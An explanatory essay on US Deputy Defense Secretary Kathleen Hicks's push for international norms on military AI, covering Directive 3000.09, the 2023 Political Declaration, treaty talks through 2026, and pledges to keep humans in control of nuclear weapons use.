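# Kathleen Hicks on international norms for responsible military AI

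## Hicks's office and the Pentagon rules behind her appeal

Kathleen Hicks was US Deputy Secretary of Defense under President Joe Biden from February 2021 to January 2025. In that post she argued that the United States should lead other countries in setting norms for the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of her evidence came from rules that the Department of Defense (DoD), also known as the Pentagon, had written for itself since 2012. The department now calls itself the Department of War on its website.

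The Deputy Secretary ranks second in the department and does much of the work of running it. In *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history of a drone program Hicks launched in 2023, she and Sherman describe the job as directing money and removing obstacles in policy, organization and procedure. Hicks typically chaired weekly meetings with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. She also signed policies that bound the whole department.

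Hicks issued the Pentagon's internal rules and spoke for them in public, but the State Department led the diplomacy on the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. DoD policy staff helped draft the declaration, a non-binding text that other governments can endorse. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled policy on AI and autonomy, described it as a collaboration across the US government in *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*, a 2024 interview at the Washington think tank CSIS.

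AI here means software that performs tasks that normally require human perception or judgment, such as recognizing a vehicle in a photograph. Horowitz compared it to electricity, a technology with many uses, and noted that much of the military's AI does office work, such as assembling files for Army promotion boards. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step. An autonomous weapon can follow simple fixed rules and contain no modern AI. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. A government that ignores a non-binding norm may lose trust or face criticism, but it breaks no law.

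Hicks linked the Pentagon's own rules to international norms in her 2023 *Keynote Address at the Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation and National Security*, given at a conference in memory of former Secretary of Defense Ash Carter. She said the Pentagon was "upholding norms of responsible behavior" and that this set the United States apart from its competitors. The remark came in a passage on widening the circle of people willing to work with the Pentagon, so good conduct was partly a way to attract partners. As proof of global leadership, she listed the department's own policies, beginning with a directive that Carter had issued, and cited no treaty or international text in that passage.

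### The rules from 2012 to 2023

Carter signed Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012, while in the post Hicks later held. Paul Scharre (2023) led the working group that drafted it and later published an annotated edition of its successor. Human Rights Watch (2023), which advocates a treaty on such weapons, acknowledges that no other country had then published so detailed a policy. Bill Drexel, writing for the think tank CNAS (2023), put the Pentagon "well ahead of the curve" in 2012. Scharre directs research at CNAS, so the acknowledgment from Human Rights Watch is stronger evidence.

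The directive's rules depend on who selects the target. Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that homes in on a ship its operator chose is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to find and attack any tank of a certain type would be autonomous.

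Most autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials in addition to ordinary testing and legal checks. Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve the weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before forces receive it. Before development, the officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon will operate within the time and area its commander intends, and that the plan for using it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for proof from realistic tests, for adequate training, and for a way to correct unintended behavior quickly.

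In February 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI of every kind, from weapons to accounting software:

- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand how a system works and how its makers built it, with data sources and methods open to audit.
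- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- Governable: a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage it or switch it off if it misbehaves.

Hicks kept these principles when the administration changed. Her memorandum of 26 May 2021, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, reaffirmed all five and added six areas of work: governance, troops' trust, the process of building and buying AI, military requirements, cooperation with outsiders, and the workforce. Under cooperation, she included allies and set the aim "to advance global norms grounded in shared values." She wrote this international goal into an internal order almost two years before the United States launched the Political Declaration.

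The memorandum also addressed a practical weakness of the principles, which list qualities but not the steps a program manager should take. Hicks ordered a working council drawn from across the department to write a plan with concrete actions, timelines and, where possible, measures of progress, and to finish it within 150 days. The result, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, came out in 2022. In Pentagon usage, "responsible AI" means AI that the department builds, tests and uses in line with the five principles.

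On 25 January 2023 Hicks approved a new version of Directive 3000.09. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* acknowledged that department rules required a reissue at about that time anyway. The original predated both the principles and the Pathway, and the new version requires anyone putting AI into a weapon to follow both. It also calls for a new review when a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating conditions change substantially, and sets up a working group to support the senior reviewers. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a trade publication, the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a full-page flowchart, but the experts it consulted saw no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

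Horowitz's account supports that reading. He called the revision "mostly a good governance move." He recalled that people outside the Pentagon suspected it of "building killer robots in the basement," while some inside believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons. The update was meant to correct both impressions. The revised directive formally remained the department's governing text into 2026. However, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon memorandum that January "apparently removed" the directive's human judgment requirement, and Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that a presidential memorandum of 5 June had ordered a rapid update.

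### Judgment, responsibility and the human in the loop

The directive's best-known sentence requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Hicks often put it more bluntly. "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," she said in remarks quoted in The Hill's *Pentagon's new AI drone initiative seeks 'game-changing shift' to global defense*. Neither statement promises to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the machine can complete a given step, though listeners could easily take either one that way.

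The US Navy already has ship defenses that fire on anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft without a human command, The Washington Times (2024) reported. A captain who expects a missile attack might switch such a system to automatic. If the radar then detects an incoming missile and the computer classifies it as a threat, the gun fires without anyone approving the shot. A sailor watches the display and can stop the system, a position specialists call "on the loop."

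This ship would violate a rule requiring a human in the loop for each shot. To comply with it, a person would have to press a button for every missile, perhaps with only seconds to act.

The directive permits the ship's defenses. Its rule requires designers to make human judgment possible, but does not specify when a person must exercise it. Engineers can exercise judgment when they limit what the gun may shoot at, and the captain can do so when deciding whether the danger at that place and time justifies automatic fire. The directive also exempts such a system from the senior review if an operator supervises it and it fires at objects, rather than people, to defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against a sudden or massed attack.

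Hicks's sentence means that the captain who turned the system on is responsible for the result, whether or not the captain ever saw the target. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, similarly told The Washington Times that someone who understands the technology's limits would always take responsibility for deploying it.

The difference matters most when something goes wrong, such as the gun hitting a friendly aircraft. Hicks's formula identifies a person to hold to account. Under the directive's formula, the question is whether the captain knew enough, and had enough control over the system's settings, to make a sound decision to turn it on. A human in the loop could have refused that shot, though a hurried sailor might well have approved it. A military could satisfy Hicks's formula and still give the responsible person very little basis for judgment, so her version, though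 firm, commits it to less than the directive does. US policy on nuclear weapons went further and required human involvement in the decision to use them.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, rejected the appeal to responsibility in a letter about the drone program Hicks launched in 2023. The group called autonomous weapons dehumanizing and unethical "no matter whether a human is 'ultimately' responsible" for the force they use. On that view, letting a machine choose whom to kill is wrong even if an officer is named as accountable afterward.

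### Vague wording and the waiver

Human Rights Watch criticizes the directive because neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version explains what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who decides. The group prefers "meaningful human control," a phrase more common in international talks, and noted that the 2023 revision deleted several uses of "control." A Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that the word had caused confusion about how control differs from judgment, and that dropping it was "cleaner." The official did not say what level of judgment would be appropriate.

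There is a reasonable case for a flexible standard. A ship's defense against missiles over open sea needs different supervision from a weapon searching for targets near a town, and one fixed level would suit neither. But a flexible standard depends heavily on the people who apply it, and outsiders cannot watch them do so. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the directive's first seven years. According to the report, this was because the United States was not known to be developing such weapons. Asked again in January 2023, the official would not discuss individual systems.

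In cases of "urgent military need," any of the senior reviewers may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review. That decision was Hicks's to make while she was in office. The general rule on human judgment and the separate duty to conduct a legal review still apply, so the power is narrower than critics sometimes imply. But a waiver removes the extra check by officials outside the program when pressure to field a weapon is greatest.

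The group also argues, less convincingly, that the revised definition of an "unintended engagement" covers force against the wrong target but no longer covers unintended harm to civilians nearby. But the full definition still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

Horowitz gave the Pentagon's answer in the CSIS interview. He agreed that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any systems." It relies on senior reviewers, and he called getting several under secretaries and the Vice Chairman to approve a weapon twice "a huge bureaucratic lift." He added that the department has its own reasons to be careful, because a weapon that behaves unpredictably is of no use to a commander. That argument is persuasive about malfunctions, which endanger American troops and waste American money, but less so about a weapon that works as planned when the plan accepts too much risk to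 civilians. It also does not meet the request for openness.

### Trust and effectiveness

Throughout her term, Hicks made the practical argument that the Pentagon needed people to trust its AI. In a June 2021 speech, reported in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, she said that operators had to trust an AI system's output, commanders had to trust its legal and ethical foundations, and the public had to trust the values behind it. A targeting aid that soldiers ignore gives no advantage, however accurate it is. Testing, training and clear limits on use would give soldiers grounds to rely on it.

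"Safety is critical because unsafe systems are ineffective systems," Hicks said at a press briefing in November 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023). The briefing marked the release of a plan to adopt AI faster, and she was responding to a worry, inside the military as much as outside it, that rules would slow the United States down against China. A year later she still rejected a choice between speed and responsibility, telling a forum on responsible AI, "It has to be both," according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*.

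The argument was also suited to persuading other governments, because a state does not have to share American values to want weapons that work as intended. Horowitz used that reasoning when he said that safe development of military AI was "in everybody's interest" and that he hoped all countries, including Russia and China, would endorse the Political Declaration.

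## The 2023 Political Declaration and the Pentagon's part in it

The Political Declaration is a two-page statement of how armed forces should develop and use AI. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control and international security, launched it on 16 February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea hosted in The Hague. Hicks had approved the new version of Directive 3000.09 three weeks earlier. Before the launch, the United States had worked on the text with "a few other countries," Boulanin writes in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a review of 2023 for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

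Jenkins told the summit that the United States approached military AI with "responsible speed." She meant that militaries should pursue the benefits of AI while acting safely and following the law of war. Hicks similarly argued that the Pentagon needed both speed and responsibility. Jenkins's remarks appear in *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law.

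The summit also produced a separate, more general "call to action," which 57 of the 80 governments present endorsed, including China and the United States. However, Boulanin reports that the organizers listed every government as an endorser unless it opted out, and that some delegations received the final text too late to study it.

### The February and November versions

The February version of the declaration had 12 points, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced. The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, released that November, has 10 measures, lettered A to J. The drafters dropped a point on human control of nuclear weapons and moved a promise of further discussions into a closing list of six commitments.

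They also loosened several of the points that remained. The February version called for personnel to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment." The second half of that phrase came from Directive 3000.09, and the November text keeps only "appropriate care." The February version also called on states to build systems that people could disengage or deactivate, while the November text lists that ability as one example of a suitable safeguard. The November text also replaced a request to publish national AI principles with a commitment to release "appropriate information," and dropped a reference to arms exports.

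The revised text adds a warning about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without judging it for oneself. It also adds a suggestion that states consider how AI could help protect civilians.

The looser wording may have made the declaration easier to endorse. At the end of October 2023 the State Department had not yet announced any endorsing states, but by mid-November there were 46. The wording was not the only possible cause, though, because recruitment had been under way for months. Clark's *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence* quotes Horowitz as saying in June that his side was "working to bring other countries on board."

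### What the Pentagon contributed

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks 2023) explains the revised text measure by measure. Shawn Steene, who advised the Pentagon's policy office on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration. Chris Jenks is a law professor who advised the Army on the law of war and did not help develop it. They wrote to promote the text, so their commentary is better evidence of what the drafters meant than of how well the measures work.

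Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of military AI with "high-consequence applications." Steene and Jenks cite the senior reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons as an example. They trace measure D, on minimizing unintended bias, directly to the Pentagon's "equitable" principle. The measure specifies "unintended" bias because a military may want some biases. For instance, an army short of air defense officers might design promotion software to favor them.

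The other four Pentagon principles are just as easy to recognize in the declaration. Measure E, on appropriate care, follows "responsible," and measure F, on auditable methods and data, follows "traceable." Measure H, on well-defined uses, and measure I, on testing throughout a system's life, both follow "reliable." Measure J, on detecting and stopping unintended behavior, follows "governable."

Many governments already knew these ideas from NATO, which had adopted similar principles in 2021. Clark reported that Horowitz said the resemblance to the Pentagon's list was "not an accident." Of the 45 governments that had joined the United States by mid-November 2023, 28 belonged to NATO, and they probably had to change little in their policies to endorse the declaration.

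Hicks contributed indirectly, by reaffirming the principles and approving the revised directive, both of which the drafters borrowed from. Steene and Jenks credit civilian and military staff at the Pentagon and the State Department, along with allies, but do not name her. Vergun reports in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that the Pentagon's policy chief, Sasha Baker, said the declaration "builds on" the department's work on AI ethics and autonomous weapons.

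### How the measures would apply to a targeting tool

Suppose an endorsing state's army buys software that searches drone video for enemy artillery and recommends targets to an officer. The officer accepts or rejects each one, and a gun crew fires only at those the officer accepts. The Political Declaration applies to this software because it covers all military AI. The Pentagon's senior review would not normally apply, because a person selects every target and the system is therefore not an autonomous weapon.

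Under measure B, the army should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews," to ensure that it uses the tool in line with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. A lawyer reviewing the tool might ask whether the software can tell a rocket launcher from a farm truck, and what the officer must check before approving a strike. Steene and Jenks write that training in the law or a system for reporting violations could also be an appropriate step. The state chooses which steps to take, and its legal duties depend partly on which treaties it has joined.

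Measure C calls for senior officials to oversee the tool if it counts as a high-consequence application. A tool that helps decide whom to shell surely should count, but the government decides whether it does, who is senior enough, and what oversight involves. The measure covers development and deployment but not use, so a minister could approve the tool once and never learn that officers were accepting hundreds of its recommendations a day.

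That possibility makes measure G important. The officer should have enough training to understand what the software can and cannot do, to judge each recommendation in context, and to resist automation bias. An officer who knows that the tool confuses launchers with trucks in poor light will look harder at images taken at dusk. Steene and Jenks expect such understanding to reduce the bias. But training may not be enough for an officer with ten seconds per target, and the measure sets no minimum decision time and no limit on the number of targets.

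Measures H and I depend on each other. Under H, the army should give the tool an explicit, well-defined use, such as finding artillery in open country. Under I, it should test the tool rigorously for that use throughout its service life. If the software keeps learning from new images, the army should also check that its critical safety features have not degraded. To use the tool in a city, the army would have to define a new use and test for it. However, the state writes the definition, and one as vague as "identifying military objectives" would give the testers little to test against. The declaration also doesn't set a maximum error rate or call for an independent tester.

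Measure J concerns failures in service, and again leaves the choice of safeguards to the state. The software might warn the officer when the images differ too much from those in its tests, and the army might keep human analysts ready to take over if it has to switch off the tool. Steene and Jenks argue that safeguards should be stronger where a failure would do more harm, which would call for strong ones here.

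An army that took these measures seriously could end up with a much safer tool, but one that did very little could still claim to have followed them all. Foreign governments and the public would struggle to tell the difference, because measure F opens the tool's data and documentation only to a state's own "relevant defense personnel." Steene and Jenks confirm that the drafters did not intend to give outsiders access. The declaration includes no inspections or complaints procedure, only a commitment to release "appropriate information" about implementation.

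### Endorsements and the first plenary

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. On 13 November the United States "joined 45 endorsing states," according to the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a press release with the same title as the declaration. The release lists all 45, so the total with the United States was 46. Some news reports gave the total as 45 because they left out the United States. By 22 November the Pentagon's news service put the total at 47, in Vergun's article, most likely because another state had joined.

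The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. The State Department organized it with the Pentagon, and 161 representatives of 60 countries took part in person or online. According to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), 54 states had endorsed the declaration by then, including one that did so during the meeting. Some of the 60 participating countries had therefore not endorsed it.

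South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were turning the measures into national policy. Pentagon staff presented a public toolkit for building AI in line with the department's principles. Participants repeatedly discussed unintended bias, which could lead a military system to mistake a civilian for a fighter. Three working groups were also planned, on accountability, oversight and assurance (testing that justifies confidence in a system). Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) lists their chairs as Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Giving most of the chairs to other governments was a sensible way to make the American declaration look more international.

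Hicks gave the last of these figures in October 2024, when she said the declaration had the support of "almost 60 nations" (*Remarks of Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen H. Hicks*, 2024). The total included the United States. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) lists Ukraine, Israel, Panama, Ethiopia and New Zealand among the later additions.

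Hicks cited the number of endorsements as a sign of American leadership, directly after saying that allies were using the Pentagon's guidelines and toolkits. She did not say that any military had changed a weapon or canceled a project because of the declaration. The briefings in Maryland show that some governments were working on policy, which falls short of changing what their forces do.

China, Russia and India did not endorse the declaration. None of them was on the State Department's list in November 2023, and The Blaze still listed all three as missing before the plenary, along with Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Important military powers did endorse it, including Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but most were American allies. The declaration could help them work together and trust one another's systems. It offered much less protection against a rival's careless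 use of AI, which was one of the reasons for wanting international norms.

### The argument for a treaty instead

Campaigners objected to the declaration from the start. By 2023 governments had spent about ten years discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A clear majority wanted a binding agreement, but the United States did not, and the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years." The coalition thought the United States was offering a text with no legal force or means of verification in order to weaken the effort to write law.

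American conduct in Geneva three months later gives this objection some support. In talks that might lead to a treaty, the United States opposed safeguards that it had been willing to recommend in a voluntary text. The chair had drafted language under which states would make sure that autonomous weapons were sufficiently predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Boulanin found that the strongest resistance came from countries that had already adopted such principles at home, notably the United States and Britain. Both argued that existing humanitarian law contained no such requirements. They also opposed a sentence requiring the people responsible for a weapon to be able to interrupt or disable it where feasible, although the February declaration had recommended almost the same thing.

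It is harder to show that the declaration prevented a treaty. The Geneva talks had been stuck for years before Jenkins spoke in The Hague, and Russia opposed more of the chair's draft than the United States did. On 1 November 2023, the day Harris announced the first endorsements, the United States voted for a resolution that put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the UN General Assembly. The resolution passed in committee with 164 votes in favor. Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. The United States supported it on the condition that Geneva remain the main forum, but a government trying to end the discussion could have voted no.

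The best argument for the declaration is its scope. The Geneva chair described autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, identify, select, track and attack targets "without further intervention." The targeting tool in the earlier example falls outside that description because an officer approves each target. So does software that assesses intelligence or plans supply routes. Even a strict, binding and widely ratified treaty on autonomous weapons could fail to cover such systems. The endorsing states also promised to pursue the declaration "without prejudice" to talks elsewhere, so a government could support both the declaration and a treaty. Austria endorsed the declaration and chaired one of its working groups while leading the push for a treaty.

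Speed was the other advantage. Governments could apply the measures without waiting for negotiation and ratification, and they were comparing their policies within months. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn warned in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that slow multilateral talks might fall behind the systems that armies were already using in Ukraine and Gaza. Horowitz had promoted the declaration while at the Pentagon, so he was partly defending his own work, but the Geneva timetable supports their warning. But a new government can abandon a voluntary arrangement just as quickly as an earlier one adopted it.

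### After the change of administration

The United States no longer convenes the endorsing states. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the process "stopped" with the change of administration in 2025, after one plenary and the creation of the working groups. Horowitz and Kahn likewise described the declaration's training and support for other countries as "previously done" and suggested that the REAIM summits take over this work. Neither account mentions a formal American withdrawal from the declaration. But beyond its wording, the declaration mainly offered regular contact among officials, which depended on Washington.

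In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, after supporting an earlier one. The Trump administration objected that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology and American forces.

The REAIM summits show the same retreat. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States joined more than 60 countries in endorsing a "Blueprint for Action," which China declined to support. The United States sent a much smaller delegation to the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, and neither it nor China endorsed the outcome, "Pathways to Action." RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) pointed out that this was the first REAIM document without the support of either country.

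Other governments hesitated too. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint texts (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 had endorsed the document about a week later, and 40 had by the end of the month. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later reached 45.

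That list is more encouraging for Hicks's case when compared with the State Department's from November 2023. Of the 45 governments that had joined the United States by then, 34 also endorsed the Spanish document, though the United States did not. The two texts differ, and a signature shows little about practice, but most of those governments were evidently willing to support principles for military AI when the United States was not asking them to.

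The treaty talks also continued. In October 2026 seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty text in 2027. A Peruvian diplomat who was to chair part of the coming review conference in Geneva suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

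The seven countries failed to launch negotiations, and the conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a weaker compromise. Governments extended their discussions for two more years and agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but they did not commit to binding rules. ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half full or half empty. The consensus rule still applies, so the United States or any other party to the convention can block the outcome of the talks.

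## The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use

The United States made a firmer promise about nuclear weapons than about other weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not specify when a person must exercise judgment, but American policy on using nuclear weapons requires a human in the loop "in all cases." Hicks wanted other countries to make a similar promise. China accepted part of that promise in November 2024, although it never endorsed the Political Declaration.

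### The wording from 2022 to 2024

In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States submitted a working paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. In it, they promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, SIPRI, 2025). They described this as long-standing policy and did not mention AI.

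That October, the Pentagon published its Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of American nuclear policy. In it, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article for the Texas National Security Review, Lin (2025) quotes the passage alongside similar promises by other nuclear powers.

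The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration repeated the three governments' wording as advice to every state. VOA reported that Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department thought even countries without nuclear weapons should adopt it, because wide support would make it "a real norm for all countries." Such countries would give up nothing, but their support could make it more embarrassing for a nuclear power to refuse.

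According to Su and colleagues, this point was removed from the November text because American consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion." They do not say which allies were troubled or by what wording. The United States kept its own promise but lost the chance to have dozens of other governments make the same one.

The same wording returned in September 2024, ten months after the United States had dropped it, in the Blueprint for Action from the Seoul REAIM summit. Many governments endorsed the blueprint, including Pakistan and the three that had written the original wording.

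### Hicks's June 2023 op-ed

Hicks made her public appeal between the two versions of the declaration, in an op-ed titled "What the Pentagon Thinks About Artificial Intelligence." Three CNAS researchers, Wallin and Drexel (2023) in *CNAS Responds* and their colleague Michael Depp, said in response that she had restated the commitment to avoid autonomous nuclear launches and challenged China to join the American effort on responsible military AI. The three differed on what the challenge was meant to achieve.

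The United States had promised to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons and hoped that China would do the same, which Drexel called "seemingly low-hanging fruit." China had not done so, and he saw few signs that it wanted to cooperate. Depp also expected little from China, but thought that this "isn't really the point." In his view, Hicks was addressing "a coalition of the already-willing," and openness to China helped reassure those partners.

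Wallin wanted the Pentagon to go further and share technical information with China on testing and evaluating AI. He argued that contact between American and Chinese engineers would not harm US competitiveness and would help both countries avoid the dangers Hicks described. His proposal concerned potentially lethal AI in general, but it exposes a gap in the nuclear pledge, which promises that a human will decide without showing a rival whether the software behind the decision works.

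Depp's reading fits the Political Declaration well, since most of its important military supporters were American allies. But he was too pessimistic about the nuclear assurance. China gave a version of it 17 months later, so Drexel was right to see it as attainable.

### Warning, advice, decision and execution

A decision to use nuclear weapons has several stages, and a pledge may cover only some of them. In the warning stage, satellites and radars look for missile launches, and people or computers judge whether an attack is real. Commanders and staff then advise the national leader on the situation and the possible responses. The leader makes the decision, which in the United States belongs to the President alone. Finally, others carry out the order. Lin points out that no known system lets a leader fire missiles directly by pressing a button. The order goes down a human chain of command,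 which is also supposed to prevent unauthorized launches.

The American wording appears to cover all four stages, because it includes "informing" a decision as well as executing it. But the word "critical" is open to argument. An official could call software that sorts radar signals routine, even if everyone further up the chain depends on it. Lin finds it unclear whether commitments to a human in the loop extend to assessing early warnings or recommending targets. Britain's separate promise of "human political control" is looser still, and a prime minister could satisfy it by simply approving what a computer recommends.

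A Soviet false alarm shows why the early stages matter. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning center near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later admitted he had not been certain. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for the flames of rising missiles.

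Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and he had no authority to launch. A pledge that covered only the final decision would therefore have allowed the Soviet Union to replace him with software. Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to launch, but they might have received the alarm without his doubts. The American pledge would protect a post like his, as long as officials counted it as critical.

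Petrov drew on knowledge that was not in the satellite data, such as how a nuclear war would probably begin. Lin makes a similar point about an American false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a working command computer. Because a realistic training tape reproduces the data that sensors would supply in an actual attack, recognizing the mistake required information from other sources. Lin argues that an AI system that combined all the sensor readings would "almost certainly" have concluded that the attack was real.

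These cases do not prove that people are generally more reliable than machines. A more trusting officer might have passed Petrov's alarm on, and better software might have given less weight to a satellite report that radar did not support. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, accepts that AI could improve early warning but cautions that rejecting a machine's output on gut instinct can be just as disastrous as trusting it too much. The best argument for having a person in Petrov's position is that Petrov had a separate source of knowledge and a few minutes to use it.

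### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Lin imagines a fully automated chain that begins with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. He thinks this would technically satisfy a requirement for a human in the loop, because the leader could still refuse. But the leader would have only the information the AI supplied. Automation bias would make refusal harder still, especially if missiles seemed to be minutes away.

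His example is a strong objection to any pledge limited to the final decision. It is less convincing against the 2022 American wording, which promises human involvement in actions critical to informing the President. A chain with nobody in it before the President would be very hard to reconcile with that wording, but one junior officer watching a screen might be enough to comply. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" or the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment," because they at least raise the question of what the person is supposed to do. Human Rights Watch's complaint about the directive also applies here, since somebody still has to define "appropriate."

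Shanahan worries about AI outside the nuclear command system. He is a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's first operational AI program, and then its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Suppose image software wrongly reports that a rival has moved its missile launchers. An analyst uses a language model to summarize that report with several others, and the summary reaches the staff who prepare the President's options. A human has handled the information at every stage, and none of the software belongs to the nuclear command system, so no one has broken the pledge. Yet the President may be basing a decision on an error that nobody knows came from a machine.

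Such errors are hard to trace because so many systems are connected. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, according to Shanahan, and many ordinary military networks feed information into them. He wants the government to study how AI in all these systems could affect a nuclear decision. At a minimum, he argues, officials should have to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This requirement is practical and missing from the pledge, but it would depend on staff knowing which of their sources had used AI.

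Another limit, according to Su and colleagues, is that a human in the loop mainly guards against accidental or mistaken use, while AI could also give a leader a reason to use nuclear weapons deliberately. If a country became much better at finding mobile missile launchers and striking them with conventional weapons, its rival might fear losing its nuclear forces and use them early in a crisis, with humans fully in control throughout. Su and colleagues suggest first extending the general promise to all nuclear-armed states, which would then identify the systems in which AI worries them most and agree on specific limits.

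Lin doubts that rivals will agree on such limits. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show what a computer is doing, and disguised code could fool even an inspector inside the building. Su and colleagues likewise consider the access needed for verification practically impossible. They still favor voluntary exchanges of information, while Lin puts more trust in self-restraint. He would start with uses where people have time to check the results and the rest of the system can work without AI, such as predicting when a missile part will fail, rather than with selecting targets in real time.

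Foreign governments also cannot verify that the United States is keeping its own pledge. The pledge may still have some value. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is handing nuclear decisions to AI could be destabilizing, and a clear public promise can reduce that fear. But a rival that distrusts the United States has little reason to assume the promise is true when making its plans.

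### The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the American account, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The Chinese account, which Lin quotes from the state news agency Xinhua, added the words "instead of AI." The leaders also agreed on the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner."

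The Lima agreement changed China's public position. China had declined to support the Seoul blueprint only two months earlier, and the White House had previously disclosed that China had refused to make such a commitment, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that the agreement followed months of Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks of any kind.

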